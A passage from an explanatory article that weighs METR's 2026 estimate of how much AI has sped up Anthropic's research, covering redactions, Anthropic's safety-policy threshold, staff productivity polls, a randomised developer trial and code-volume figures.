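This calculation adds the causes together, but they may multiply instead. Without AI's 0.72, the pace would be 1.18, and 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. The difference between 1.6 and 1.7 is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's two inputs. The table uses the additive method and includes a 50% share because METR is more confident that AI accounts for a majority than that it accounts for 80%.

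| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Pace from AI alone, 50% share | Pace from AI alone, 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times (models from all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Every row shows some effect from AI, but the low figures would be hard to notice from one year to the next, while the high ones would transform the field. The AI Futures Project used a figure of 1.7 when it revised its forecasts in November. That is a fair reading of METR's central figures, but it should carry a wide margin of error.

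These figures compare Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, not with the pace it would have had without AI. If ideas have become harder to find, for example, the pace without AI might have fallen to 0.8 of its old level. A pace of 1.9 would then mean that AI had made progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If some other improvement would have raised the pace anyway, the speedup from AI would be less than 1.9 times.

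### How METR could be wrong

The redactions are the most serious weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements and estimates of how quickly methods are improving. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

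METR criticised the redactions, even though it needs companies' permission to do this kind of work and notes that such criticism could affect its future access. That risk might tempt an evaluator to be gentle. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. A subpoena could let legislators see the evidence without the company having to publish it where competitors could see it.

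AECI also measures a narrow kind of ability, since it consists mostly of clearly specified tasks that are easy to check. METR is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. If Anthropic's researchers became twice as fast at improving benchmark scores but no faster at making models with good judgement, the index would still show a doubling in speed.

The baseline may have been slow, which could matter just as much. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

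METR also lists reasons the true acceleration might be larger than its estimate. Some growth rates appeared to have risen further very recently, which a full-year average would partly hide. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The index has sometimes understated how quickly a model's real-world effects were growing.

The finding covers only Anthropic, which may partly have been catching up, and OpenAI reported only a small increase in its own pace. If AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should benefit too, since it has comparable models and uses them heavily. The gap could mean that Anthropic uses AI better, but it makes other explanations specific to Anthropic, such as catching up, more likely.

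METR's evidence is much better than the companies' own statements. It shows fairly convincingly that Anthropic's scores have risen faster since late 2025. It also includes a reasonable argument that AI is now the main reason, but most of that argument can't be checked.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day METR published. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

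McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for hiding summary figures, such as how much a particular bottleneck has eased. Those figures would help outsiders judge the claim without revealing how Anthropic achieved the result. However, METR says it was difficult even to describe some of the redactions without giving away sensitive information.

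He also promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the threshold in its safety policy.

### The threshold of a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Under the July 2026 version, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

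The policy's wording matters because METR's figure is so close to two. A twofold speed-up that is mostly due to AI would probably count, even if AI's own contribution is 1.7, because the policy doesn't require AI alone to double the pace. Expecting to reach twice the pace is also enough. But the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a rate 20% above that average, METR's 1.9 would be about 1.6 by the policy's standard.

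Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Her reading is reasonable given METR's central judgement of about twofold, but the margin of error on the 1.9 figure is too wide to tell whether the company is above or below two.

Anthropic's own figures have also changed over the past few months:

| Source | When | Speed-up |
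|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report | August 2026 | Significant, but less than 2 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Before METR's report | About 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment | November 2026 | 1.9 times |

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't establish that the acceleration is increasing. The 1.5 was a minimum, and according to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher than the 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. Those models must have scored above the earlier trend line to raise the estimate, which is a sign of continued fast progress. But all three numbers fall within or at the edge of METR's interval, so they could be estimates of the same unchanged pace.

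The August figure is harder to reconcile with the rest. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. But the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements.

The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

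Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but they give very different impressions because the policy's threshold is exactly two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

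This episode is a good reason not to rely on a laboratory's public summary alone. A company about to sell shares may benefit from appearing to progress quickly, but it may also want to avoid crossing a threshold that brings extra obligations, so it isn't obvious which way its figures will be biased.

### Why staff gains shrink on the way to the model

Much of the other evidence measures individual research uplift, meaning how much more each researcher gets done with AI. To compare it with METR's estimate, we need to work out how much of that gain turns into improvements to the model.

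Cotra does this in two steps, since labour is only one input to better methods and better methods are only one source of progress.

Suppose that methods and training compute each normally contribute half of progress, and that research output is the square root of labour times experiment compute. If AI makes labour L times as productive and nothing else changes, then

overall pace = ½ + ½√L.

| Gain in staff productivity | How much faster methods improve | Overall pace |
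|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Under these assumptions, staff have to become nine times as productive to double the laboratory's pace. Cotra's estimate for the start of an acceleration is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten for today because sustaining the new pace takes more and more labour.

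The speed-up depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for limited compute. If research output grows with labour to the power of two thirds instead of one half, a fivefold gain is enough to double the overall pace. If the power is one third, doubling the pace takes a 27-fold gain. Researchers don't know which power is closest to the truth, so they can't convert individual gains into a laboratory's speed-up with any precision.

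Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold staff gain from Mythos would raise the overall pace by only 13% in the formula above. If his estimate was right and still applied in October, AI couldn't have caused most of a doubling. Either the newest internal models help far more than Mythos did, his estimate was too low, or much of Anthropic's acceleration had another cause.

### What staff report

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model estimated their average gain at about 12 times, in informal Slack polls and interviews. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

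Cotra points out that the 12-fold figure agrees surprisingly well with the roughly tenfold gain her calculation requires. The agreement lends her estimate some support, but it could still be off by a factor of two or more in either direction, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly and with little thought, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

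Respondents may not have been thinking of their whole job. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part 12 times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/12, or about 63, so the researcher is only about 1.6 times as productive overall. The same person could honestly answer "12 times" if asked how much AI speeds up their work while they are using it.

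Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. Everything would have to speed up, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain, but the post's author considered a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely for the models of the time.

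Survey design causes further problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these.

### The developers who thought they were faster

METR's best-known demonstration of this is a 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers. IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how it worked. The programmers had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. They listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their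 screens and reported how long each task took.

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even after finishing, they believed it had made them 20% faster.

If we take the last figure to mean 20% less time, they thought a task that would take 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 12-fold figure to eight, which is still a large gain. But we have no reason to expect the error to stay the same size when people work with several agents at once and have only a vague idea of how long the job would have taken without the agents.

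The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps today. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and their tools were far less capable than those of late 2026. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said at the time that the Claude 4 models were already a big improvement on those in the trial. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, cautioned that time saved is only one aspect of productivity.

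By February 2026, METR had newer data and described AI as speeding up software developers. The study of a software company by He and colleagues also suggests that AI increased completed changes by about 46%. That is far less than a 12-fold increase, but the company's developers used public models and had to work with a lot of old code. Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled at using AI and have better models, so their gain is probably higher than 46%, but nobody has measured it in a randomised trial.

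### Counting code

Anthropic's records of its own code avoid the problem of people misjudging how long their work takes. In the second quarter of 2026, the company merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumes that today's code is as good and concise as the old code, then applies several standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's work. He stresses that this is his own opinion, that some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

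Suppose, as a simple model, that research output is proportional to code raised to the power s, where s is coding's share of the work, and that everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives twice the research output if s is a third (8^(1/3) = 2), and about 1.5 times if s is a fifth. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, which gives about 1.6 times the output when s is a third.

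A roughly twofold gain is therefore plausible, but the quantity of code alone can't establish it. Under the formula for the overall pace, a twofold gain would speed up the laboratory by about 20%. The code figures cover the spring, before the newest internal models existed, so they don't contradict METR's larger estimate for October. But they suggest that if AI is responsible for most of a doubling, much of its effect must have arrived within a few months.

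Tom's Hardware reports a larger gain on one of Anthropic's internal tests, in which each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The result shows that models have become very good at one useful kind of research engineering. But it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times as cheaply, because its engineers will already have found many of the same savings in the code for its largest models. Tom's Hardware adds that the figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

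### Who leads the work

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI carries out, and Claude is already involved in more than 90% of the tasks. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

A rise in the share of research tasks done by AI doesn't show that research is getting faster. If AI did 90 of every 100 tasks instantly, but those tasks had taken only 30% of researchers' time, the other ten would still take 70% of the original time, and research would be only 1.4 times as fast. If AI then took over half of those ten, the speedup would be much larger.

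In interviews with METR, researchers said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but the researchers also described early signs that it soon might. If it does, the speed-up could grow quickly even though the share of tasks involving AI is already close to its maximum.
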